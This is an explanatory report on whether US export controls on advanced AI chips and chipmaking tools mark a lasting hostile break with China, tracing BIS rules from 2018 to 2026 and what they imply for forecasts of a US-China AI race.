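# Has US technology policy toward China become fundamentally more hostile, and what does the answer change in forecasts of an AI race?

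## What is being restricted, and what would count as a fundamental shift

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how may go to a given country or buyer. The United States has used such rules against China, on and off, since the early Cold War. In October 2022 it applied them broadly to the advanced computer chips behind artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips, and in November 2026 it extended them to computing power that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Observers disagree about whether these controls are a lasting break in how Washington treats China, the latest step in a long hardening, or leverage that presidents trade away in negotiations. Anyone forecasting a US-China AI race has to take a position on this question, even if only implicitly.

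### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department licenses weapons. BIS numbers each item on its Commerce Control List, and the most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the buyer. Sometimes the buyer alone makes a licence necessary, because BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only under licence. BIS can also refuse a licence for an unlisted product that is headed for a military use.

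*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how the government reviews an export license application. BIS has nine days to decide it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may each review it and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial; a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through three committees, the highest of them at cabinet level, and the committees must finish within 90 days. A dispute can then go to the president, who has no deadline.

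A licence requirement is therefore some way short of a ban. Its effect depends on the review policy, the standing instruction that tells officials how to treat applications, and a president can loosen or tighten a control by changing that instruction alone. Even a "presumption of denial" leaves room for approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of Congress, cites reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to two Chinese firms on the Entity List, the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, between November 2020 and April 2021. (A licence is only a permission, so actual shipments may have been smaller.)

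Enforcement is thin for a system of this reach. Fergusson and colleagues counted 23 domestic field offices in the BIS enforcement office in 2021, plus control officers in seven foreign countries. They check some buyers before a licence is granted and some deliveries afterwards. A criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; the civil fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. But many of the rules bind a seller only if it has "knowledge" of where the goods will end up, so it is slow work to prove diversion, the delivery of controlled chips to a buyer without a licence for them. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, in 2024, and the criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration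 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

US rules apply to goods abroad in two ways. The first depends on content, and most controlled products need a licence for onward shipment if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of them. The second depends on how a product was made. Under the foreign-direct product rules, the law firm Akin Gump explains, the United States can claim jurisdiction over a product with no American parts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the product must both come directly from specified US technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does, and be going to a specified place, buyer or use.

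Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it, so the chip never enters the United States. The factory still needs a licence from Washington if it etches and tests the chip on machines derived from American technology, the chip is powerful enough, and the factory knows the chip is bound for China. BIS applied this kind of rule in 2020 to chips made for Huawei and in 2022 to advanced chips for China as a whole. The version for advanced chips now applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

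The controls have two gaps. The first is that they rely on technical thresholds, so a designer can build a product that falls just below one. When BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 chip in October 2022, the company made the A800 for China, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS controlled the A800 a year later, and Nvidia then made the H20. The second gap is remote access, in which a firm uses chips in another country's data centre over a network. The firm imports nothing, so a rule about shipments does not apply to it. The rule of November 2026 addresses this indirectly by requiring a licence for the chips themselves when the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that serves Chinese-headquartered companies above a set amount of computing power.

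### Why chips, and who makes them

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips do far more cheaply than ordinary ones. This processing power is usually called compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, or about 36 over three years. Newer chips matter because they lower the cost of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the company's best chip of 2016. A country without the newest chips can still train models on older ones, but it needs many more chips, more money and more electricity.

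The supply chain for advanced AI chips is unusually narrow. Nvidia, an American company, designed over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, but it does not own the factories that make its chips. Taiwan's TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, by another Epoch AI estimate. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

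American leverage comes mostly from supplying the software and tools used to design and make chips, rather than from making the chips. The American Society of International Law's note *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) gives the US share of world chip fabrication as 12%, down from 37% thirty years earlier. But US firms dominate design software and several kinds of chipmaking tool, and *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Chinese manufacturers could not make advanced chips at home without them. Washington also needs the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, because toolmakers in those countries could in principle build machines without American technology and sell them to China.

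### The main steps, 1989 to 2026

- June 1989: The United States stops arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square killings.
- August 2018: Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act, a permanent legal basis for dual-use controls.
- 2019–2020: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List, then restricts chips made for it abroad.
- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools for China.
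- October 2023: BIS adds chips designed to fall just below the 2022 thresholds.
- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more organisations.
- January 2025: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets worldwide chip licensing; BIS abandons it in May.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List limits to affiliates, then suspends this from 10 November for a year (Federal Register (2025)).
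- January 2026: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eases review for certain chips.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access and adds licence requirements for five more countries.

### Five tests of a fundamental shift

A policy can get stricter every year and remain the same kind of policy. Calling it qualitatively more adversarial is a stronger claim, and five tests help make that claim precise.

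1. The stated aim. A government may want to keep ahead of a rival or to hold the rival back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the older US aim a name, the "sliding scale": stay a couple of generations ahead, and no further. Under that aim, the limit on what China may buy rises as American technology improves. If the aim is to hold China back, the limit stays where it is while the frontier moves away. Thresholds are thus evidence about aims, and often better evidence than speeches.

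2. Breadth. How much of the exchange between the two countries do the controls cover? An earlier brief by the Congressional Research Service, also called *U.S. Export Controls and China*, found that in practice the government restricted only a small percentage of US technology exports to China. A shift in kind would show up as controls on whole classes of activity that used to be free, such as ordinary commercial chips, services by American engineers, investment, or rented compute.

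3. Survival of a change of president. What has to survive is the substance, since new administrations like to repeal their predecessors' rules by name. In November 2026, for instance, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan, and in the same document kept the worldwide reach of the direct-product rule for chips.

4. Resistance to bargaining. If officials believe that a control protects national security, they should be unwilling to give it up for a tariff cut or a purchase of soybeans. According to the Congressional Research Service, past US practice was to reject Chinese efforts to negotiate over controls. A control that one government lifts in return for an unrelated favour was functioning as leverage, whatever its preamble said.

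5. An answer in kind. Hostility between states involves two parties. A diplomatic protest, or a complaint of the sort China lodged at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, is a weak response. A matching restriction on something that the other side's industry needs is a strong one.

The tests measure different things, so adding up passes and fails would be a mistake. Breadth and retaliation show how intense the rivalry is at a given moment. The policy's aim, its survival under new leaders and its resistance to bargaining show whether there has been a lasting change.

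Whether a policy of holding China back counts as a fundamental shift depends partly on the baseline, because it looks like a break from the policy of 1995 but more like a return to that of 1955. In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang 2022), Wolf, a former BIS official, says that Cold War controls had a larger strategic purpose, whereas those of the 1990s and after covered items with an identifiable link to weapons and deliberately did not single out countries. Strategic controls once applied to China too, and from 1952 the United States and its allies ran a committee, CHINCOM, solely to coordinate restrictions on the People's Republic. By 1977 Congress had decided that Communist rule should no longer determine whether a country faced controls.

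One short episode shows that a single measure can meet some of these tests and fail others. In May 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they would need a licence for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US firms. The measure was a marked escalation in breadth, since Chinese chip designers in general depended on the software. It also fits an aim of holding China back, though the quick reversal makes it doubtful that this was the motive. There was retaliation in kind, or at least each government was withholding an input that the other's manufacturers wanted. But the measure plainly fails the bargaining test. It lasted only weeks, so we can't know whether it would have survived a change of president. Analysts could have cited the episode as proof of a new cold war in June 2025 and as proof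 that every restriction was negotiable by August.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

Much of the writing about a US-China AI race takes the form of scenarios, which are connected accounts of how events could unfold. For example, a laboratory makes a discovery, a government reacts, and a rival steals the result. Scenarios are useful because a reader can check whether each step follows from the one before, and ask what would have to change for the story to end differently.

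A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date, for example a 70% chance that a given chip will still need a licence for China on 31 December 2027. Anyone can score the forecast once the date has passed. The commonly used Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. This forecast scores 0.09 if the chip still needs a licence and 0.49 if it does not. A single score is little evidence of skill, but a hundred such forecasts show whether the events the forecaster gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

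Some scenario writers also attach a probability to their story, which has to be small if the story is detailed. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, even though it makes it more convincing. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss a scenario merely because events went another way. A fairer criticism would be that it rested on an assumption its author never examined.

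Stories of an AI race very often rest on an assumption about the relationship between Washington and Beijing. The author has to give each side some amount of compute, and China's amount depends on what the United States allows it to buy or rent and on how much it obtains despite the restrictions. The author also has to decide whether the leading side would slow down for safety, which depends partly on whether it trusts the other side to do the same. An author who never mentions China is still assuming that Chinese laboratories are too far behind to affect the outcome and will stay there.

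Such an assumption can have a large effect. One condition of the January 2026 rule, according to the Federal Register text, limits shipments of an approved chip to China to 50% of the volume that goes to US customers. Define the compute gap as US firms' compute divided by the compute available to Chinese firms, and suppose, with invented figures, that US firms have 10 units and Chinese firms have 1. Over the next year, US firms add 10 units, 4 of them in the form of the approved chip, and Chinese firms add 1 unit of domestically made chips. If no American chips reach China, the totals are 20 and 2, and the gap is still 10. If Chinese firms buy up to the limit, they gain another 2 units, the totals are 20 and 4, and the gap falls to 5. Two scenario writers with identical views about the technology would therefore differ by a factor of two on the compute gap after one year if one assumed a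 firm ban and the other assumed sales up to the limit.

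## The view that October 2022 was a break

The stated aim of American export controls changed in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, Sullivan (2022) told a technology summit that the country could no longer settle for a sliding scale that kept it "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS issued rules that seemed to put that aim into effect. People who think US policy broke with its past usually date the break to those three weeks.

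The new aim has no upper limit, so it gives a government a reason to refuse any sale that would help the rival catch up. Sullivan also thought that year's restrictions on Russia had shown that controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. But he did not name China in that part of the speech, and he spent more of his time on investment at home, including $52 billion for American chipmaking. The United States could widen its lead by speeding up its own progress or by slowing China's, and the speech leaves some doubt about which he had in mind, whereas the October rules were much more clearly meant to slow China.

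### What the rules of 7 October 2022 restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began with finished chips. Any chip above a performance threshold needed a licence to export to China, whoever the buyer was, and officials would presume against granting one. A chip crossed the threshold if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handled, was at least 4,800. For 16-bit numbers, that means at least 300 trillion operations a second. The data-exchange condition excluded powerful chips for single machines, such as games consoles, and covered those that work by the thousand in data centres.

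BIS wanted to keep this computing power out of weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It restricted civilian buyers too because a narrower approach had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. Gregory Allen recounts this in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the fullest early case for a break. He argues that by 2022 Washington had given up trying to separate China's military from its commercial technology sector, because Chinese policy deliberately joins the two.

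The next restriction targeted Chinese chip designers. Allen cites a brokerage estimate that Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China. Blocking its best products would leave a large market to Chinese designers, so the rules exploited their dependence on American software and on foreign factories that use American machines. Those factories now needed a US licence to make any chip above the performance threshold for a Chinese company. BIS set a wider restriction for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and seven national supercomputing centres. Allen reads it as stopping foreign factories from making any chips for them.

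Allen describes this as choking off access to design software, which slightly overstates it. The 28 already faced a presumption of denial when they tried to buy such software, and other Chinese designers could mostly keep buying it until the short-lived restriction of May 2025. In 2022 they lost the chance to have their most powerful designs made abroad.

China could respond by making the chips itself, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted chipmaking equipment. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives a threshold for each kind of factory. The restrictions covered factories making logic chips, which do the computing, of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (a smaller number means a newer generation). They also covered factories making the two main kinds of memory, DRAM at 18 nanometres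 or less and NAND flash with 128 layers or more. Export licences for Chinese-owned factories making any of these chips faced a presumption of denial, while officials would review licences for foreign-owned factories in China case by case.

The argument depends heavily on where the logic line was set. According to Allen, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. The line therefore covered chips SMIC could already make, and the company's most advanced factories lost access even to older American machines that less advanced Chinese factories could still buy.

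BIS also restricted the components used to build chipmaking equipment. A Chinese toolmaker trying to replace the American equipment that its customers could no longer buy would need parts such as precision lasers and mirrors, and often only one firm, in the United States or an allied country, makes suitable ones. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, treats the restriction on components as one of two truly new measures in the package.

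The other was the restriction on people. American citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the United States and American companies now needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Earlier rules of this type generally applied only if the person knew that the work would contribute to a weapon or another prohibited use. The new one applied "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined", so it no longer depended on the identifiable link to weapons that had been typical of American controls since the 1990s. Toolmakers stopped servicing their machines in Chinese factories, many of which need maintenance every couple of days, according to Sheehan. At least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms were US citizens, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, and they may have had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

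### The argument for a transformation

BIS had used most of these legal instruments before, though separately. *A Seismic Shift* acknowledges this but still calls the package "the most expansive export control action in decades" and a fundamental shift intended to slow China's development dramatically, "if not freeze" it. The case for a break therefore rests mainly on the restrictions' combined effect.

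Allen argues that the October rules completed a policy begun a month earlier, when the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics of the September policy replied that it would help China in the long run, because Nvidia's Chinese competitors would get its lost revenue and use it to improve. Allen thinks this reasoning is sound but shows only that the September policy was incomplete. Under the October rules, Chinese designers have the customers but can't get their best chips made abroad. Chinese factories can't buy the machines needed to make those chips, and Chinese toolmakers can't buy the parts to build the machines. This is what he means when he writes that the United States had begun "strangling with an intent to kill". He also makes a testable prediction that the administration would hold the performance limit for chips constant as the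 technology advanced, so that the gap widened every year.

Matthew Reynolds of CSIS compares the rules with the previous twenty-five years. The first Trump administration had persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced lithography machines. In practice this put a ceiling on Chinese chipmaking, but Reynolds finds little evidence of a systematic strategy behind it. The October rules set an explicit ceiling and "actively seek to degrade China's current chipmaking capabilities", whereas earlier measures had at most tried to prevent the next advance. This is probably the most persuasive point in the case for a break, because the sliding scale can't explain it. A government content to stay two generations ahead has no reason to set back a rival that is already eight years behind.

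Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees about the scale of the change but is more interested in the risk Washington took. Chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by working closely with one another. As long as Chinese designers could use Taiwanese factories, and Chinese factories could buy American tools, they had little reason to work with weaker domestic partners. Selling China good technology therefore kept it dependent and preserved American leverage. A ban would hurt Chinese firms immediately but push them to work together. Washington had argued over this trade-off for years. With the October rules, in Sheehan's account, it bet that losing components and foreign engineers would hurt Chinese firms more than their new collaboration would help them.

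He had been among those who warned against the bet. He expected a devastating effect for one to three years. Over four to ten years, he thought China would find other suppliers, partly because foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. After Washington restricted satellite exports, the US share of that market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later. Beyond ten years, he called the effects deeply uncertain. If he is right about the government's reasoning, the decision was a turning point whatever its results, because the government chose to use up leverage it had previously tried to keep.

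The Chinese government described the policy in similar terms but condemned it. Reynolds reports that Beijing called the rules "technological bullying" and took them as confirmation that the United States wants to contain China and block its rise. At the Party Congress that month, Xi Jinping spoke repeatedly of self-reliance in science and technology. Some American observers also spoke of containment. ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* describes the administration as "explicitly attempting to contain Chinese technological development" and predicts years of intense competition as a result. The disagreement is about who is to blame. Beijing blames the United States, while Allen presents the rules as a response to decades of Chinese espionage, forced technology transfer and repression.

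Beijing's agreement that October 2022 was a break is weaker evidence than it seems. Reynolds traces the Chinese belief that the US is trying to contain China back at least to the Trump administration's measures against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A government that already believed this in 2019 would have taken almost any new restriction as proof.

### How the policy widened in 2023 and 2024

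BIS revised the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China with slower links. It dropped the condition about data exchange and added a lower threshold to catch weaker chips that a buyer might use in greater numbers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, simply cutting the required score from 4,800 to 1,600 would also have caught obsolete data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. So BIS introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Newer chips pack more computation into the same area, so a high density is a sign of advanced manufacturing.

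Suppose two data-centre chips both have a performance score of 2,000. One has 300 square millimetres of logic, which gives it a performance density of 6.7, above the limit of 5.92, so it needs a full licence. The other spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, has a density of 2.5, and needs no licence. A designer could therefore build a legal chip for China by making a large, modern processor and disabling much of it. Nvidia took roughly this approach with the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer working cores.

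| | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips needing a full licence | Score of 4,800 and a 600 GB/s link | Score of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Unchanged |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | No China-wide limit | No China-wide limit | Above 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre |
| Reach of the chip rules | China | 43 more countries, and Chinese-owned buyers worldwide | Unchanged |
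| Chipmaking tools made abroad | Mostly outside US control | Mostly outside US control | Covered if they contain a chip made with US tools, with exemptions |

The geographical change in 2023 was at least as important as the technical one. BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to stop firms getting round a control. Under the new rule, an H100 going to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany needed a licence, though the same chip going to a German company did not. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, concluded that the United States was asserting itself as "the de facto regulator of the global semiconductor industry". But Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from American and other foreign cloud providers, which left a large gap in the controls.

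In December 2024 BIS restricted China's access to fast memory. An AI processor sits idle while it waits for data, so fast memory determines how much of its power a customer can use. By one estimate, memory accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Allen cites an analysis by Timothy Prickett Morgan, co-editor of The Next Platform, which found that the new limit left China with a type of memory dating from 2016. Chinese buyers could not use even that for AI. BIS also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, by the law firm Thompson Hine's count, and claimed authority over advanced chipmaking tools from almost any country, reasoning that a tool could fall under American rules if it contained even one chip made with American equipment. It exempted 33 countries from some of these restrictions,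 including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

Officials also changed how they explained the controls. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security described its rules as restricting chips used in military applications. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it said the purpose was to "further impair" Chinese production of advanced chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted by MeriTalk, spoke of impairing China's ability "to indigenize the production of advanced technologies" that threaten American security. She still called the approach targeted, but it was now plainly also aimed at China's effort to do without American suppliers.

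### Was it a small yard?

The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning that it would guard a few technologies closely, leave the rest of trade alone, and not try to stop China's economic growth. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), Commerce Secretary Raimondo said that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications" and that her department would minimise unintended effects on trade.

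This defence is stronger than its critics usually allow. Chinese factories could still buy tools for making older generations of chips, which are used in cars, appliances and many weapons. The Congressional Research Service puts direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China at $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024, a fall of 38%. That is a serious loss of business but far from an embargo, and the figures exclude sales through third countries. Nvidia at one point expected to sell over a million H20 chips in China in 2024, for about $12 billion. Allen himself lists protecting American sales of less advanced products as one of the policy's three purposes, and he points out that the controls, unlike those on Russia, did not aim to cause a recession.

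The yard was small if one counts products rather than users. The restricted chips and machines were a modest part of the trade between the two countries, but the rules applied to every Chinese user of those products, hospitals as well as missile laboratories, because BIS had concluded that it could not reliably tell them apart. BIS acknowledged in the 2022 rule that the restricted machines also make chips of "great commercial promise" for communications, health care and transport. The administration was trying to stop the growth of advanced chipmaking and large-scale AI in China, including the civilian kind, though it is fair to say that it was not trying to stop the growth of the Chinese economy. The slogan made it easy to overlook that civilian chipmaking and AI were among the targets.

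Allen's talk of strangling also describes the policy's design better than its execution. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 and kept doing so, though a senior official had said the controls would end such production. By late 2024 it was making tens of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, though it had once expected to make hundreds of thousands. Chinese firms bought American equipment through shell companies. The December 2024 additions to the Entity List left out CXMT, the strongest Chinese maker of the relevant kind of memory, because Japan objected, according to an unconfirmed trade report. This suggests that officials weighed the largest possible lead against allies' wishes and American companies' sales, and sometimes put those wishes and sales first. It doesn't show that they secretly wanted China to keep up.

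### The five tests in January 2025

Allen's prediction about the chip line gives the best evidence on the policy's aim. By the end of 2024 Nvidia had introduced its Blackwell chips, two generations after the A100 of 2020. Under the old sliding scale, China would have been close to being able to buy the A100 freely, but the chip still faced a presumption of denial. In over two years BIS had not raised the original score of 4,800, and the only new line it had added was lower. This meets the test of aim, as far as two years of evidence can.

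The controls also meet the test of breadth. They covered ordinary commercial chips and the work of American engineers, and a separate set of rules in 2024 restricted American investment in Chinese chips and AI. The main activity still open was renting computing power, which the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 proposed to restrict. But the restrictions, though new in kind, applied to a narrow range of goods and affected a small share of trade.

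There is no sign that the Biden administration traded away any of its chip rules for a commercial concession. In December 2024 Allen thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that Washington would lift chip controls in exchange for relief for Nvidia from a Chinese antitrust investigation. But officials may never have received a tempting offer, so the record doesn't show whether they would have refused one. The next administration's trade talks would be a harder test. China had also only begun to retaliate in kind, with restrictions on gallium and germanium and the case against Nvidia.

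The remaining test is whether the policy would survive a new president, which no evidence from before 20 January 2025 could settle. Joe Biden had kept and extended Donald Trump's restrictions on Huawei, but this is evidence about the durability of the older policy. It also makes October 2022 harder to defend as the date of the break. Sheehan's own account of the restrictions begins in 2018, with ZTE and then Huawei, and describes four years in which Washington worked its way down the supply chain. Raimondo called the October rules "the next logical step". *A Seismic Shift* quotes a former under-secretary of commerce who said that the change was "not a surprise", since he had been suggesting for more than a year that the old policy might have "run out of gas".

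## The view that hostility grew gradually

Raimondo called the October 2022 rules "the next logical step", which implies that there were earlier ones. People who hold this view think American attitudes to China had hardened for years under presidents of both parties, and that the rules did what much of Washington already wanted. They disagree about when the hardening began. Jacobin's *The Bipartisan Origins of the New Cold War* (2024), an essay in a socialist magazine, dates current policy to the Obama years and notes that Pentagon leaders were promoting "great-power competition" in 2015. Studies of political language put the start earlier, in the early 2000s.

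The timing affects forecasts because some causes of hostility are easier to remove than others. A few officials can reverse a decision made by a Few officials, but a change of mind that spread through both parties over twenty years will probably outlast any one president.

### Controls before 2022

The United States banned almost all trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and kept the ban until 1971. It then loosened its controls for nearly two decades, largely because it wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s it sold China weapons, including torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. It stopped those sales after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989. Congress wrote the arms embargo into law the following year, and it is still in force.

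Controls on civilian technology went on loosening, under the approach that Sullivan much later called a sliding scale. In 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China a computer that exceeded 7,000 million operations a second, on the measure the government then used. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 million, about 27 times as high.

A long dispute in Washington lay behind these limits. One camp, strongest in the Commerce Department and the technology industry, wanted to outpace China. It argued that American firms should sell freely, except where a product had a clear military use, and spend the profits on the next generation of technology. It also argued that if American firms had to refuse a sale, a European or Japanese competitor would make it. The other camp, strongest in the Pentagon and Congress, wanted to restrict China because it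 expected civilian technology to reach the Chinese army sooner or later.

For a long time neither camp won outright. The restrictors got their way on satellites in 1999, when Congress moved satellite export licensing from Commerce to the State Department after a scandal over American help with Chinese rockets. In 2007 BIS gave each side something. It began to require licences for some otherwise uncontrolled goods if the seller knew they were for the Chinese military, but it let approved civilian buyers in China skip individual licences. On the gradual view, Sullivan's speech of September 2022 marked the restrictors' victory in this old argument.

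The restrictors had been gaining ground since about 2016, as the cases of two Chinese telecoms companies show. In March 2016 BIS put ZTE on the Entity List for reselling American equipment to Iran, but suspended most of the restrictions while the company negotiated. ZTE pleaded guilty a year later and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred it from buying American goods for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and shut down its main operations within a month. After an appeal from Xi Jinping, President Trump restored ZTE's access in return for another $1 billion fine and new management. The Senate voted to reinstate the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

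Huawei was a larger company, and Washington treated it as a danger in itself, although the Entity List notice of May 2019 also cited alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. Huawei kept buying foreign-made chips until BIS extended its direct-product rule to them in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. In December 2020, BIS also added the chipmaker SMIC to the Entity List, with a presumption that it would deny licences for equipment needed only to make chips of 10 nanometres or less.

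In October 2022, BIS reused something from each measure. The ZTE case had shown how quickly a Chinese company could fail without American parts. The Huawei rule gave BIS a tested way to control foreign factories. SMIC's listing set a technical limit based on equipment needed "only" for advanced chips, which left a gap because most chipmaking machines can serve several generations. In 2022 BIS set a stricter limit, closed that gap and applied the result to all of China. Apart from the restriction on people, the new rules contained little that was legally new.

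US restrictions were near their peak in 1950, fell for most of the next fifty years with interruptions in 1989 and 1999, and rose steadily only from about 2016. The policy record therefore supports the gradual view for only about six years. Evidence for a longer trend has to come from what Americans said about China.

### How presidents came to sound like Congress

Geyiktepe and Rodrik (2026), in *The China Backlash*, collected a large set of presidential and congressional records, newspaper articles, social media and think-tank reports. They used automated text analysis to measure how often each kind of source covered China, and how positively or negatively it presented the country. Measuring these separately helps because China's economy grew enormously over the period, which would have led people to mention the country more often even if nobody's opinion had changed.

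In presidential sources, the balance of positive over negative language about China has fallen steadily since the early 2000s, well before Trump took office. By contrast, Congress, the news media, social media and think tanks were persistently negative about China, even in the decades before 2000. Geyiktepe and Rodrik therefore describe a convergence, in which presidents gradually stopped presenting China more favourably than the other sources did.

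They also found no evidence that presidents had played a significant part in setting the national tone. Both the long historical record and shorter-term changes suggested that language about China spread from the bottom up. If so, we shouldn't expect Congress and the press to soften their tone because a president speaks warmly of Xi Jinping.

This is good evidence against any account in which Trump, or Biden's advisers, invented the hostility. It supports the gradual view less clearly, because hostile language outside the presidency was there all along and for decades had little effect on export controls. Only the presidents' agreement with it grew. BIS answers to the president, so this convergence may explain how long-standing hostility finally led to new rules, but Geyiktepe and Rodrik measured language and did not test that step.

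Other studies suggest where the pressure from below came from. *Import competition and U.S. sentiment toward China* (Arezki, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses local news to build an index of sentiment in American communities. The index peaked in 2007 and then turned negative, and it fell further in places that faced more competition from Chinese imports. Sentiment also worsened on political, military and security matters, so people who lost out from trade seem to have come to distrust China generally. The 2007 peak is hard to reconcile with a press that was negative throughout, but the two teams used different sources and measures, which may explain the discrepancy. *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.‑China Free Trade* (Leung, 2025) gives companies a larger role, arguing that some firms lobbied against trade with China and helped legislators present the issue as one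 of harmful foreign behaviour, a framing that moves voters who don't much care about economics.

Presidential candidates' criticism of China was more uneven. Marandici (2023), in *A Second Cold War?*, studied the televised debates from 1960 to 2020 and found that anti-China mentions peaked in 2020, during the pandemic. Glanzel, in *Ripped Off*, a law review article on the Trump years, points out that the George W. Bush and Obama administrations had also complained about China, over religious freedom, currency and the theft of intellectual property. In his view, the Trump years differed in how much attention the administration gave China and in the policies that followed, rather than in the substance of Trump's attack.

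### The US-China Tension index

A separate line of research measures tension between the two countries rather than opinions about China. In *U.S.-China Tension*, Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024) search seven large American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for articles that contain at least one term from each of three lists, which cover the names of the two countries, the subjects they disagree about, and words that suggest tension.

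To choose the terms, the researchers drew a random sample of about 4,000 articles, 5% of all those that mentioned both countries. Six research assistants at the Federal Reserve Board read the sample and marked the articles that discussed rising tension, a little over 900. Three sorting algorithms picked out the words typical of those articles. The words fell into economic, security and ideological groups. The researchers then removed words that brought in irrelevant articles, such as "virus" and the surnames of Chinese leaders.

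Each newspaper's contribution for a month is the share of its articles that match, divided by the standard deviation of that share over the whole period. This keeps a paper with volatile coverage from dominating. If 1% of a paper's articles match in a given month and its standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, the paper contributes 2. The index is the sum of the seven contributions, scaled to average 100 from January 1993 to September 2023. A value of 200 would mean that tension took up about twice its usual share of the news.

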